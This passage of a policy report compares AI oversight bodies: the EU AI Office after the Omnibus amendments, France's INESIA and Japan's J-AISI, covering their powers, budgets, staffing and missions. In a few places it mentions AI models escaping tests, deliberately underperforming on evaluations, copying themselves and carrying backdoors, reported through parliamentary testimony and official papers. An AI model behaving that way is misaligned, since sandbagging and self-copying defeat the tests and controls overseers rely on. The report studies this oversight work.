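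Although the rules for hiring software were delayed, the AI Office gained responsibility for more of the systems that people use every day. It is now the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office would supervise a CV-screening program that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, but German authorities would supervise the same program if a small German firm built it on a model rented from OpenAI.

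Legislators left several sensitive areas with national authorities, including critical infrastructure, the courts, regulated products, and systems provided by police, border agencies or banks.

The Commission had proposed to define the Office's new powers later, in implementing rules of its own. Parliament and the governments wrote them into the law instead, which makes them harder to weaken. The Office can:

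- demand documents, and order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them;
- inspect a company's premises in the EU, question its staff and seal its records;
- make a company's promises legally binding, and publish its decisions;
- fine a company up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3 percent for most other breaches, and add daily penalties until it cooperates;
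- order a system off the market, after notifying the national authorities concerned;
- charge a company that has broken the rules for the cost of the investigation.

If a national authority reports a suspected breach, the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

The two new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, make the Office responsible for checking that the big developers' chatbots have reasonable safeguards against producing nude images of real people without their consent. The high-risk rules will add to the Office's work from December 2027. The Office may also run an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to small firms, which the European Commission planned to open in 2028. Running it would combine supervision with helping companies reach the market.

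The Commission estimated in its proposal that these tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it would move from other work. The remaining 38 matches the number of new posts that now depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If these are the same posts, the Commission justified them by the new work on AI systems and the sandbox, so they would do little to ease the shortage of specialists in frontier models. Legislators added a sentence to the Act promising the Office "adequate resources", but it is subject to the normal budget procedure and so guarantees no money.

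This could displace some safety work without any change of mandate. The safety unit might have to lend specialists to an urgent case about a nudifier app in the same week that a frontier model escapes from a test. The Office would have to choose between the two, although both would be proper safety work.

### A postponement or a change of priorities?

The first evidence that the EU has drifted is how its leaders described the Omnibus. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents it as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness", and the minister who spoke for the governments at its adoption called it a decisive step towards a more competitive Union. The original Act also had economic aims, but in 2024 legislators judged that the high-risk rules could start in August 2026, and they changed their minds before the rules had produced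 any results.

The way legislators set the new dates also counts against the official explanation that the delay was due to missing standards. If that were the whole reason, the Commission's original mechanism would have worked better, because it would have started the rules soon after the standards arrived. Legislators instead chose the latest dates on offer, which apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies can repeat the argument that worked in 2025. Meanwhile, rules meant to prevent harm from AI will start 16 months later, and people who are harmed have lost a proposed route to compensation.

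The case against drift rests on what legislators refused to change. They kept the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems almost intact, and rejected the Commission's plans to abolish the registration duty and to free companies from any duty on AI literacy. They also banned two more practices. Most importantly, they left the rules on frontier models unchanged, although the companies had asked for a two-year pause on those too. Legislators also gave the regulator power to enter company offices, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had put growth above safety.

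Defenders of the delay can also argue that the rules might have protected few people in August 2026, because a duty mostly produces paperwork when nobody can enforce it and there is no agreed way to measure compliance. This is a serious argument for a short delay, but a weaker one for a long delay, and it does not justify exempting products launched in the meantime.

The Omnibus weakened protection against everyday harms, temporarily for most people and perhaps permanently for people assessed by exempted systems, but it did not weaken the AI Office's mission. On the scale used for the American and British institutes, the Office's legal basis and powers rate as mixed, because legislators strengthened its powers but delayed some of the duties it will enforce. The Office has not drifted by that standard, because its purpose and the risks it covers have not changed.

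The change also favoured growth rather than national security. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended text, shows that the Act still excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Like Britain, though, the EU gave less priority to unfair treatment by ordinary software in 2025 and 2026 while keeping loss of control on the agenda. British ministers took bias out of their institute's work, whereas the EU set a date for returning to the subject.

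The best test of the EU's intentions is whether the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidance for makers of regulated products and to specify which of their duties it will limit. If the standards are ready by then and the rules start on schedule, the Omnibus will have been a postponement. A second "stop the clock" bill in 2027 would make it much harder to believe that the standards were the main reason for the first delay.

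## France: an AI institute placed under the national defence secretariat

INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security, opened on 31 January 2025. The secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry steer it jointly. INESIA's founding aims were security and wider use of AI, which in other countries are usually taken as signs that an institute has drifted from its original mission.

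### Four members and two supervisors

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts or employ anyone in its own name. Its mission was to bring together French specialists who already had employers, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Inria had already worked on evaluation with the other three members for over a year, under agreements that predated that work.

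Inria, the national computing research institute, contributes scientists and runs research programmes for the state. LNE, the national measurement laboratory, contributes testing experience. By the time INESIA opened, LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software, image recognition and robots. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, has expertise in how attackers break into systems. PEReN, a centre of expertise at the economy ministry, helps regulators examine digital platforms and had worked with Inria on the RegalIA project.

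The SGDSN, which works for the prime minister rather than the defence ministry, is also in charge of ANSSI, one of the members. The other supervisor, the business directorate (DGE), belongs to the economy ministry, as does PEReN, another member. Alexis Bacot, who directs AI projects at the DGE, told parliament's science office (Opecst) in April 2026 that the directorate subsidises AI innovation, encourages companies to use AI, and prepares France for the EU's AI Act. He called the Act a framework of trust that favours adoption (*Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA »*, 2026).

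A year before INESIA opened, the think tank Institut Montaigne called for a more powerful body, a French AI authority with evaluation as its main tool, in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024). The government's looser arrangement was quicker to set up because it needed no new organisation, and it gave INESIA access to experienced testers from the first day. But the testers still answer to their own employers, so ANSSI would presumably deal with a serious cyberattack on French hospitals before helping INESIA test a model.

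### A founding mission about trust

INESIA has three missions, according to LNE: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, said at the launch that the institute would help people understand the models and "use AI in confidence", as quoted by indiplomacy. In its student-run security newsletter, *Bulletin de veille cyber* (2025), Club Cyber de l'AEGE traced INESIA to the Seoul Declaration of 2024 and expected it to work with the British institute and help write safety standards.

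These missions are broader than the British ones in that they include evaluating reliability. The institute can therefore test a medical chatbot for ordinary mistakes, which the British founders did not list among their priorities. The missions are also vaguer. None of the three mentions weapons, manipulation or loss of control, and "securing advanced models" could cover all of these or only protecting models from hackers.

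The government's AI plan, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025), presents INESIA as a source of public confidence. It lists the institute among ways to "tame" AI, after help for teachers and public discussions in "AI cafés". It also calls INESIA the first institute of its kind in Europe, although Britain already had one.

### The Paris summit: from danger to opportunity

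The timing of the launch, ten days before France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, explains some of this language. The summit was the successor to the safety meetings at Bletchley and Seoul. Campus France said the events in Paris were aimed at "improving international action in favour of artificial intelligence". The government wanted to attract investment and show that AI could be useful at work and in schools, so it treated risk mainly as something that might put people off.

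France had chosen this theme before US Vice President J.D. Vance spoke at the summit. His speech therefore cannot have led to the founding of INESIA or shaped the summit's programme, although it may have made the change of tone look sharper.

The summit programme still covered risk. Inria's representatives called the summit a continuation of the international discussion of evaluation and risks, and specialists met at scientific conferences in the days before the leaders arrived. But the programme gave most attention to risks that security agencies and companies already knew how to handle. At one of the scientific conferences, on 7 February, ANSSI presented *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, which became the best early example of the kind of work INESIA's members do together.

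### What the members study

ANSSI's paper analyses how attackers could compromise AI systems and recommends ways to make cybersecurity part of their design and use. Nineteen foreign partners signed it, as did five French institutions: Inria, LNE, PEReN, the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. The first three and ANSSI are the four members of INESIA, so all its members supported the paper a week after the institute opened.

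ANSSI also organised a summit exercise on the same subject at the Campus Cyber, a centre for the cybersecurity industry. Participants worked through 11 questions about cyber risks to AI systems. In its review, ANSSI (2025) called for closer cooperation between AI and cybersecurity specialists. Its evidence of the exercise's success included 57 press articles, which indicate public interest but not whether any system became safer.

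Both projects mainly treat the AI system as a target to be protected from attackers, who might poison its training data or trick it into revealing secrets. UK AISI, by contrast, tests whether a model could break into a company's network by itself. A hospital that uses AI needs to assess both risks, because a system that is well protected against intruders can still do something dangerous on its own.

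Inria's research is broader. In September 2026 it launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). INESIA contributes to the programme, as Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy head for science, had told the science office in April. The programme's budget is somewhat smaller than that of the British Alignment Project and its subject is wider, so it will probably fund less work on whether advanced models obey their developers.

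Gerbeau told members of parliament that evaluating models and their security was still a very open subject, and that researchers had made little progress on guarantees for statistical systems such as today's chatbots. He also said that AI agents raised questions of cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. Inria's leaders therefore know about loss of control, but INESIA's published missions do not specify which of its four members should study it, or whether any of them should test frontier models for it before release.

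### How much the host decides

The defence secretariat's influence is easiest to see in the fact that the officials who steer INESIA were also working out what AI meant for French defence. When the government revised its national strategic review, its main statement of defence policy, Chappaz spoke to the defence committee about AI and cyber threats together. She listed the SGDSN and ANSSI among the bodies taking part, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Officials with these duties are likely to notice a hostile state's use of AI sooner than a bank's unfair credit model.

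But the ANSSI paper is weaker evidence of the host's influence than it looks. ANSSI must have written most of it before INESIA existed, and a cybersecurity agency would study attacks on AI whoever supervised the institute. The choice of members probably shaped the early work more than the choice of supervisor. If the government had included the health safety agency or the anti-discrimination ombudsman as members, the same supervisors would have received different proposals.

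The economy ministry's influence favours business adoption of AI instead. Much of Bacot's testimony was about productivity, including the figure that 26 percent of small and medium-sized French firms used AI in 2025, up 13 points from a year earlier. For an official with that job, a good evaluation lets a company buy a product with confidence. This goal can support safety work, since customers who see honest test results may avoid a dangerous product, but it conflicts with safety work when the results would discourage customers from buying a French product.

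Having two supervisors may limit both tendencies, because the SGDSN has little reason to hide a weakness to help sales and the DGE has little reason to let the institute become secret. However, neither supervisor's main job is to prevent accidents with advanced AI.

French politicians also use "security" to mean independence from foreign technology. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the domestic intelligence service would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, and said France could not accept new strategic dependencies (Xinhua, *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but a French model can be as unreliable or as hard to control as an American one. If the institute spent its time certifying domestic alternatives, it would move away from its founding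 missions even if its name and supervisors stayed the same.

### Money for AI, and money for checking it

On the same day, Lecornu promised an extra €655 million to develop AI, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). Xinhua reported that the money would go to infrastructure, computing power, research, companies and industry. This is almost fifty times the budget of Inria's evaluation programme. The comparison is rough, because some of the research money could also pay for evaluation, but it gives an idea of the government's priorities.

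It is also uncertain when the money will arrive. Boero (2026) pointed out in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* that the draft budget for 2027 has no article on AI and does not clearly show the €655 million, even though the government had created a dedicated authority called ARIANE. The funds may be inside a larger figure, because Lecornu had placed them in France 2030, an investment plan that covers many technologies. The plan also supports INESIA.

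According to the Sénat, France's upper house, the defence secretariat received €318 million for 2026, an increase of €23 million. The budget gave priority to cybersecurity, foreign digital interference and support for the intelligence services. INESIA may benefit indirectly because ANSSI is part of the secretariat, but an increase meant for defending government networks will fund tests of frontier models only if officials decide to use it that way.

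INESIA's staff belong to its members, so a headcount is a poor guide to how much work it can do. Someone at LNE, for example, might spend one day a week on INESIA's projects and four on paid tests for companies. UK AISI employs its own testers and can put a whole team on a new model in the week it arrives. The French arrangement suits planned research better than urgent testing of new models.

### What auditors and parliament worry about

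The national auditor, the Cour des comptes (2025), examined the whole national AI strategy in November 2025. It found that the government had started the strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025, without a prior evaluation. Several announced priorities, especially training and help for the industries most affected by AI, had produced very little or nothing. The auditors feared that France would fall behind. They thus criticised the state for doing too little to spread AI, and a government that took this criticism seriously would put more money into adoption rather than testing.

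The government's later measures fit that advice. Besides the €655 million, the government created a directorate for AI and digital technology, the DIAN, at the economy ministry. In *Création de la « Direction de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique »*, an opinion piece for the free-market site Contrepoints, Delpech (2026) complained that the ministry enlarges structures or adds new ones but never abolishes any. If the DIAN takes over the DGE's part in steering INESIA, officials who run an AI strategy would replace officials who support business in general. That might bring INESIA more expertise, or more pressure to help the strategy succeed.

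At the April hearing, Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, an independent French centre for AI safety, told members of parliament about models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, and others that can copy themselves in experiments. He wanted the EU to enforce its existing laws strictly, and public investment in AI to depend on the systems being safe and reliable. He also called for a binding international agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to ban the most dangerous uses and capabilities.

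Senator Corinne Narassiguin, chairing the discussion, concluded that existential risks were still very much present but that people had rather neglected them in favour of short-term ones. She then asked about sovereignty, and the four speakers who replied kept to that subject. The hearing was about new uses of AI, so the exchange is only weak evidence of French priorities. Gerbeau said that public researchers had far less money than the technology giants but insisted that they were still competitive. The funding gap matters more for evaluation, because testing a frontier model thoroughly takes computing power as well as talent.

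President Emmanuel Macron invited researchers, practitioners and industrialists to the Élysée for a meeting on AI *sécurité* on 9 November 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The invitation doesn't commit the government to anything, but its focus differs from that of Macron's previous gathering of the field in Paris, which was presented as being about action and opportunity.

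### Can INESIA drift?

| Indicator | INESIA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Held | Security and trust in AI were the founding aims |
| Risks covered | Unclear | The missions are too general to compare item by item |
| Legal basis and powers | Held | No legal personality at the start or since |
| Host ministry | Held | SGDSN and DGE, though the DIAN could change the second |
| Money and staff | Unclear | Resources belong to the members; new €13.5 million programme |
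| Published work | Unclear | Members publish under their own names |
| Access to unreleased models | Unclear | No published agreement settles it |

INESIA has not drifted from its mission under the rule used for the other bodies. This result is less informative than Britain's, because INESIA was founded for security and adoption and can do more of both while keeping to its mission. It could drift in other ways, for instance if it stopped supporting regulators or put promoting French products ahead of evaluating them.

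The rule also measures only whether a mission changed, so it leaves out what the mission covers. INESIA kept its mission, but that mission never listed alignment or control. Even with its narrowed mission, the British institute is still doing more about loss of control than INESIA has publicly committed to do.

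## Japan: a safety institute rewritten into a growth plan and enlarged

On 7 April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy, proposed giving the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) the new purpose of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its paper, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* ("Direction for strengthening AISI (draft)", 2026), also sets out plans to double the institute's staff within a year and have it test whether frontier models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. J-AISI started as a small office for evaluation methods and acquired most of its security and growth work later, whereas France included both security and wider use of AI in its institute's mission from the first day.

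### A law to promote AI

The growth aim comes from the AI Promotion Act (in full, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology), which parliament passed on 28 May 2025 and which took full effect on 1 September. On its page about the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the Cabinet Office says the law was introduced because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were anxious about the risks.

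The first worry was well founded. In 2024 only 27 percent of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 60 percent in Germany and 81 percent in China, according to *AISIへの期待* ("Expectations for AISI") (Saito, 2026). Private investment in AI in Japan that year was $0.93 billion, less than a hundredth of the American figure. Saito, a Cabinet Office official, opened a talk to J-AISI's partner companies with these numbers, which suggests that the government expected the safety institute to help close the gap.

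An expert panel had settled the law's approach in December 2024. Its members wanted the government to be able to ask Japanese and foreign companies for information, but to regulate only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily, as Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). They also advised the government to keep reviewing the rules as new risks appeared, according to the official summary of their report, *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要*.

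The law created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every minister belongs to, and required the government to write a basic plan for AI. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (Murakami, 2026), by J-AISI's director, outlines the law's principles. Under these principles, Japan should keep its research capability and become more competitive because AI matters to the economy, society and national security. The law also calls for transparency, so that people develop and use AI properly.

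The state's main tool is Article 16, as the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Officials collect information on how companies develop and use AI, and analyse cases in which someone infringed people's rights by using it for an improper purpose or in an improper way. They can then give the companies guidance, advice or information. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures, but neither article carries a fine.

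A company that sells a "nudifier" app of the kind the EU banned in its Omnibus would risk a large fine there. In Japan, officials can investigate the company and tell it what to change, but if it ignores them, the AI Promotion Act lets them do nothing more, and they have to look for another law that the company has broken.

### Two national plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The plan aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, a phrase officially translated as "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Four months later, officials reused the Japanese phrase in J-AISI's proposed purpose.

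The plan presented AI as a remedy for a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. But it also called for the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) to immediately expand to about twice its size, as the institute noted in its March 2026 report.

A second plan followed in July 2026. The news agency Jiji Press linked the revision to rapid progress in AI. According to its *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the government had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when it warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks in the June draft. However, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had asked for a fuller plan by the summer before the cabinet had adopted the first one, so the new models probably affected the second plan's content more than its timing.

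*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) is mostly about growth. Ministers want companies to build "vertical AI" for particular industries and "physical AI" for robots and machines, and they expect faster adoption to add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth. About 180,000 government employees were already involved in the rollout of the state's own AI platform. The plan keeps the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country but adds the condition that Japan should pursue it "while ensuring safety and security".

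The document is blunter about risk than one might expect. Ministers describe AI's dangers as increasingly complex and serious, citing large-scale failures in which one malfunction sets off another, unclear responsibility for what AI agents do, and cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself. They promise to use Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act more quickly and to keep reviewing the Act.

The plan's chapter on governance gives J-AISI a job fairly close to that of the British institute. J-AISI is to evaluate frontier models to deter threats to national security, write guidelines for AI agents, collect reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, and help set international standards. Ministries must also find ways to use its test results to improve rules and guidance. Although the growth slogan describes the plan's aim for the whole country, J-AISI's own role is mostly about safety and security.

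### What thirty people could and could not do

In December 2023 Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the creation of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). It opened two months later to research safety evaluation and possible standards, study how to carry out such evaluations, and cooperate with foreign counterparts. In a July 2026 presentation, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, its secretariat traces the institute to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary international commitments that Japan launched in 2023 when it chaired the G7. The institute's guides are also voluntary.

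The institute produced a lot for its size. By March 2026 it had revised its guides on evaluation and red teaming and catalogued known attacks on AI systems. It had also published a framework for responding to AI incidents and released an open-source tool for companies to test their own products. Over 30 organisations had joined its working group on robots, healthcare, data quality and product assessment.

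Some of this work was closer to business consulting than to safety research. In March 2026 J-AISI published two manuals for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. It says the manuals should help companies balance "maximizing ROI" (return on investment) with reducing risk. They may well prevent accidents, since a company with nobody in charge of AI is unlikely to notice a problem early. But J-AISI had very little staff time to spare, and the manuals took some that could have gone into testing models.

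The Cabinet Office was unusually frank about the results in its April paper. It said J-AISI lacked the researchers and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or to evaluate models itself. J-AISI had not become the command centre for Japan's national laboratories and could only use what they produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also paid the electronics company NEC and others to develop a tool that automatically checks for harmful outputs, which it also released under its own name. This appears to be the open-source tool that J-AISI lists among its achievements.

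The security gaps were more serious. J-AISI did not examine whether a model might malfunction on purpose, try to steer people's opinions or contain a backdoor. Officials blamed a lack of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

J-AISI's staff had described similar problems a week earlier. Civil-service pay made it hard to recruit specialists, and J-AISI is a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information. More funding alone would not solve either problem.

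The admissions are probably accurate, although officials also had a reason to make the institute look weak, because their paper argued for enlarging it. The admissions are specific, they embarrassed the government that had founded J-AISI, and they fit the published output.

#### The agreement with Anthropic

J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi in Tokyo. The two sides agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks to measure capabilities and risks, and discuss where the technology is going.

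The published terms give J-AISI a partner that knows how frontier models behave, which a team with no laboratory of its own could hardly have found otherwise, but they do not promise access to models before release. Takaichi thanked Anthropic for its help with safety and, in the same meeting, said she hoped it would invest more in Japan, for instance by setting up a development centre. A government seeking a company's investment might hesitate to publish a poor test result for that company.

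### The ruling party asks for a Japanese version of UK AISI

On 19 December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published an emergency proposal on J-AISI, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*. The committee mainly wanted AI developers worldwide to commission J-AISI to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would at first rely on other public bodies and private firms for the testing, and later build its own laboratory. The committee also wanted the institute to become much better at evaluating cyber risks.

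The committee took UK AISI as its model. It demanded that J-AISI grow from 30 people to 60, that every ministry send staff, and that the institute be free to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. It also demanded that the Cabinet Office join the economy ministry in supervising the institute, and that both provide stable funding.

Developers who can commission a test can also choose not to, so J-AISI would have to be useful enough for companies to want its opinion. Anthropic or OpenAI might see some benefit, since an evaluation by a respected Japanese body could reassure Japanese customers and catch problems that only appear in Japanese. But an institute that depends on invitations has a reason to please developers, and a 30-person office offers a large American company little that UK AISI does not already provide. The EU AI Office does not depend on invitations because it can demand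 access.

Takaichi took up the idea the same day. She told her ministers to aim for 200 people, "on a par with Britain", and to gather them from every ministry, from industry and from universities. Strengthening J-AISI was the second of her six main instructions, and she justified it by citing growing public anxiety about whether AI is safe. Most of the others concerned AI investment, including more than ¥1 trillion of public money, or AI adoption.

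The first money came from the supplementary budget for the 2025 fiscal year, which set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI. The corresponding budget a year earlier had provided ¥380 million, so the amount rose about 23 times. It is to pay for:

- methods for testing whether models produce safe output in Japanese, which J-AISI would pass on to companies;
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents;
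- research by AIST, a national industrial laboratory, on robots that work alongside people;
- studies in preparation for evaluating frontier models, agents and robots before release, including work towards a dedicated test facility.

Only the last item directly serves the LDP's main request, and for now it pays for preparation. Some of the money will also go outside the institute, as with the robot research. A supplementary budget covers a single year, so J-AISI cannot safely use it to offer long-term jobs to the specialists it most needs, which is why the party had asked for permanent funding.

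### The April 2026 paper

The full version of the proposed purpose has two parts. J-AISI should have the information and technology needed to provide "trustworthy AI", and it should make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Cabinet Office derived three missions from this:

1. Serve as a hub for information on AI safety, and so help good, trustworthy AI products and services to spread.
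2. Speed up innovation and make Japan's AI industry more competitive, through international standards on AI and its safety.
3. Deter events that threaten the security of the state, such as danger to people's lives and property, by collecting information and acting on it early.

Preventing harm comes third among the missions, and officials describe even that mainly as a matter of national security. In 2024, J-AISI's first task was research on safety evaluation. The new first mission, spreading trustworthy products, still depends on safety because someone must check whether the products deserve trust, but the institute would now measure its success by how many products spread.

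The Cabinet Office listed four activities that would carry out these missions, and they look much more like the work of a safety institute.

| Activity | Work up to March 2026 | Plans from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make yardsticks for AI | Guides on evaluation, red teaming and data quality | Benchmarks for agents, robots and individual industries; help with a certification scheme |
| Evaluate models itself | Study meetings and collection of vulnerability reports | Tests of how people could misuse frontier models, starting with companies that have signed agreements |
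| Collect and share information | Guide to incident response | A system for handling major incidents with companies; technical help with Article 16 inquiries |
| Lead international cooperation | Membership of the International Network | Joint projects with other countries and AI companies |

J-AISI's help with Article 16 inquiries would cover deepfakes, copyright, and discrimination by AI in hiring and education. Japan therefore planned to give its institute more work on bias a year after British ministers had told their institute to stop working on it. The Japanese officials also wanted J-AISI to share incident reports with the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat, and to use Japan's security-clearance system to protect sensitive information.

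#### Borrowing from three foreign models

Japanese officials sorted foreign institutes into three types and proposed to take the best from each. In the first, Britain and the United States build their own testing capacity to secure a technical advantage. In the second, the EU and France rely on law and market rules. In the third, Singapore, Canada and Korea use open-source tools and research communities to promote the use of AI. Under the officials' proposal for Japan, companies and public researchers would design benchmarks together, and the government would have its own testers, who would also give technical help in drafting guidelines or laws.

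The comparison is rather crude, since INESIA has no regulatory powers and Canada's institute mostly funds research. It also understates how hard it would be to combine the British and Singaporean models, because the first needs secrecy and expensive specialists while the second depends on publishing tools that anyone can use. J-AISI would have to do both with far fewer people than UK AISI, which has over 200 staff according to the paper.

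In the heading above this comparison, officials called the three types strategies for *anzen hoshō* (national security), a term the founders had kept out of the institute's name. Elsewhere in the paper, officials noted that the British institute had shifted towards security and the American one towards competitiveness and national security, so they knew about both changes when they drafted the new purpose. The growth slogan, however, came from Japan's own plan.

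#### Sixty people, then a hundred

J-AISI had 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also worked for other organisations. The roadmap in the paper sets a target of 60 staff by March 2027, the end of the 2026 fiscal year, and 100 two years later. Takaichi had asked for 200, but officials gave no date for reaching that number.

To fill posts quickly, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 people for a year or two. It planned to assign five to data quality, certification and guidelines for industries such as healthcare and finance, three to AI security and national defence, three to administration, one to foreign relations and one to a survey of how people use AI. The largest group would therefore help companies adopt AI safely. The 13 posts show which staff the government needed first, but not the balance of the whole institute, because J-AISI hoped to hire researchers and engineers separately.

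The roadmap also includes tests covering chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. It anticipates artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) but lists no test of whether such a system would obey its operators. UK AISI has studied that question since its founding.

### What the government had adopted by December 2026

| Measure | Proposed or agreed | Status in early December 2026 |
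|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | In force since September 2025 |
| Cooperation with Anthropic | October 2025 | Signed |
| ¥8.8 billion for J-AISI | 2025 fiscal year | Budgeted |
| About 60 staff | December 2025 | Government policy, with a target date of March 2027 |
| 100 staff | April 2026 | Draft roadmap |
| 200 staff | December 2025 | Prime minister's instruction, without a date |
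| New purpose and three missions | April 2026 | Draft |
| Evaluation of frontier models for security | December 2025 | Adopted in the second Basic Plan |
| Cabinet Office as joint supervisor | December 2025 | Proposal that needs a change of law |
| Safety duties and penalties for AI companies | November 2026 | Outline of a bill, not yet before parliament |

The new purpose carries more weight than a draft normally would, because J-AISI had already put a milder version in its own report on 31 March. There, it aims to help make Japan "one of the world's leading countries" in developing and using AI. But it states this aim when introducing its future plans, and at the front of the same report it still describes itself as an organisation that studies and promotes evaluation methods and standards for AI safety.

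In July the government was still promising to expand J-AISI's staff and prepare a place for it to test models. By November, a government working group described the institute as carrying out safety evaluations of AI models. Seven months earlier, the Cabinet Office had said the institute could not do this by itself. The working group's description may include evaluations by partners, so it is only weak evidence that J-AISI's own staff now test models.

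#### A bill with duties and penalties

Work on the law moved faster. The working group, chaired by a University of Tokyo professor, first met on 28 October 2026 and had circulated an outline by 18 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) lists five things the group wants in the law: a duty on companies to keep their AI safe, a duty to report serious harm and answer official questions, a state power to recommend or order measures, penalties for disobeying, and a larger role for J-AISI.

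The group had learned that some companies, which it did not name, refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16. Members had also pointed out that the article applies once someone's rights have been infringed, so officials may be unable to demand a report about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, where supervision is meant to prevent accidents.

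Under the proposal, a company would be penalised only for refusing to report to the government or disobeying the government's instructions, not simply for failing to make its model safe. The duties would apply to providers of highly capable AI that people in Japan use to a certain extent, wherever the provider is based. They would cover misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction or explosives, as well as unexpected behaviour by an AI that seriously disrupts society. This second danger is close to what the governments at Bletchley called loss of control.

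Six companies gave evidence. Anthropic's Japanese branch said that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including a requirement to report serious incidents. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release, and wanted incident reports only for cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese model developer, worried that rules that did not cover foreign services would burden only domestic companies. The group accepted much of this advice. It also said that regulating the development and use of AI as such would be inappropriate, and that the national policy of promoting AI and raising competitiveness did not need to change.

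Members have not yet decided how capable a model must be before the duties apply. EU and Californian legislators set the threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model, but one member of the group expected that amount to fall over time and thought the law should also use direct measures of ability. That would require a skilled public tester, and J-AISI is the obvious candidate. Its test results might then determine whether a company has legal duties, a much weightier role than writing guides.

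On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Takaichi had announced the review on 9 November at the French meeting on AI security. She called there for closer international cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the final document (Ziegler, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, 2026).

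The five matters in the working group's outline do not include a new supervisor for J-AISI. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise the agency that houses it, as the institute explained in January in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果* (2026). The bill would be a convenient place to add the Cabinet Office as a supervisor, but the government has not yet committed to doing so.

### A growth institute that tests for weapons

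In 2026 Japanese officials added competitiveness to J-AISI's proposed purpose while giving the institute more money and more dangerous things to test for. One explanation is that growth has begun to displace safety and that the new testers will mainly serve growth. The order of the three missions supports this, as does the plan to assign more borrowed staff to industry guidance than to security. A Cabinet Office funding plan for J-AISI's guides, tools and benchmarks gives higher private investment in AI as the intended result. If officials judge the institute by that investment, its director will have little reason to assign scarce specialists to a study that might frighten investors.

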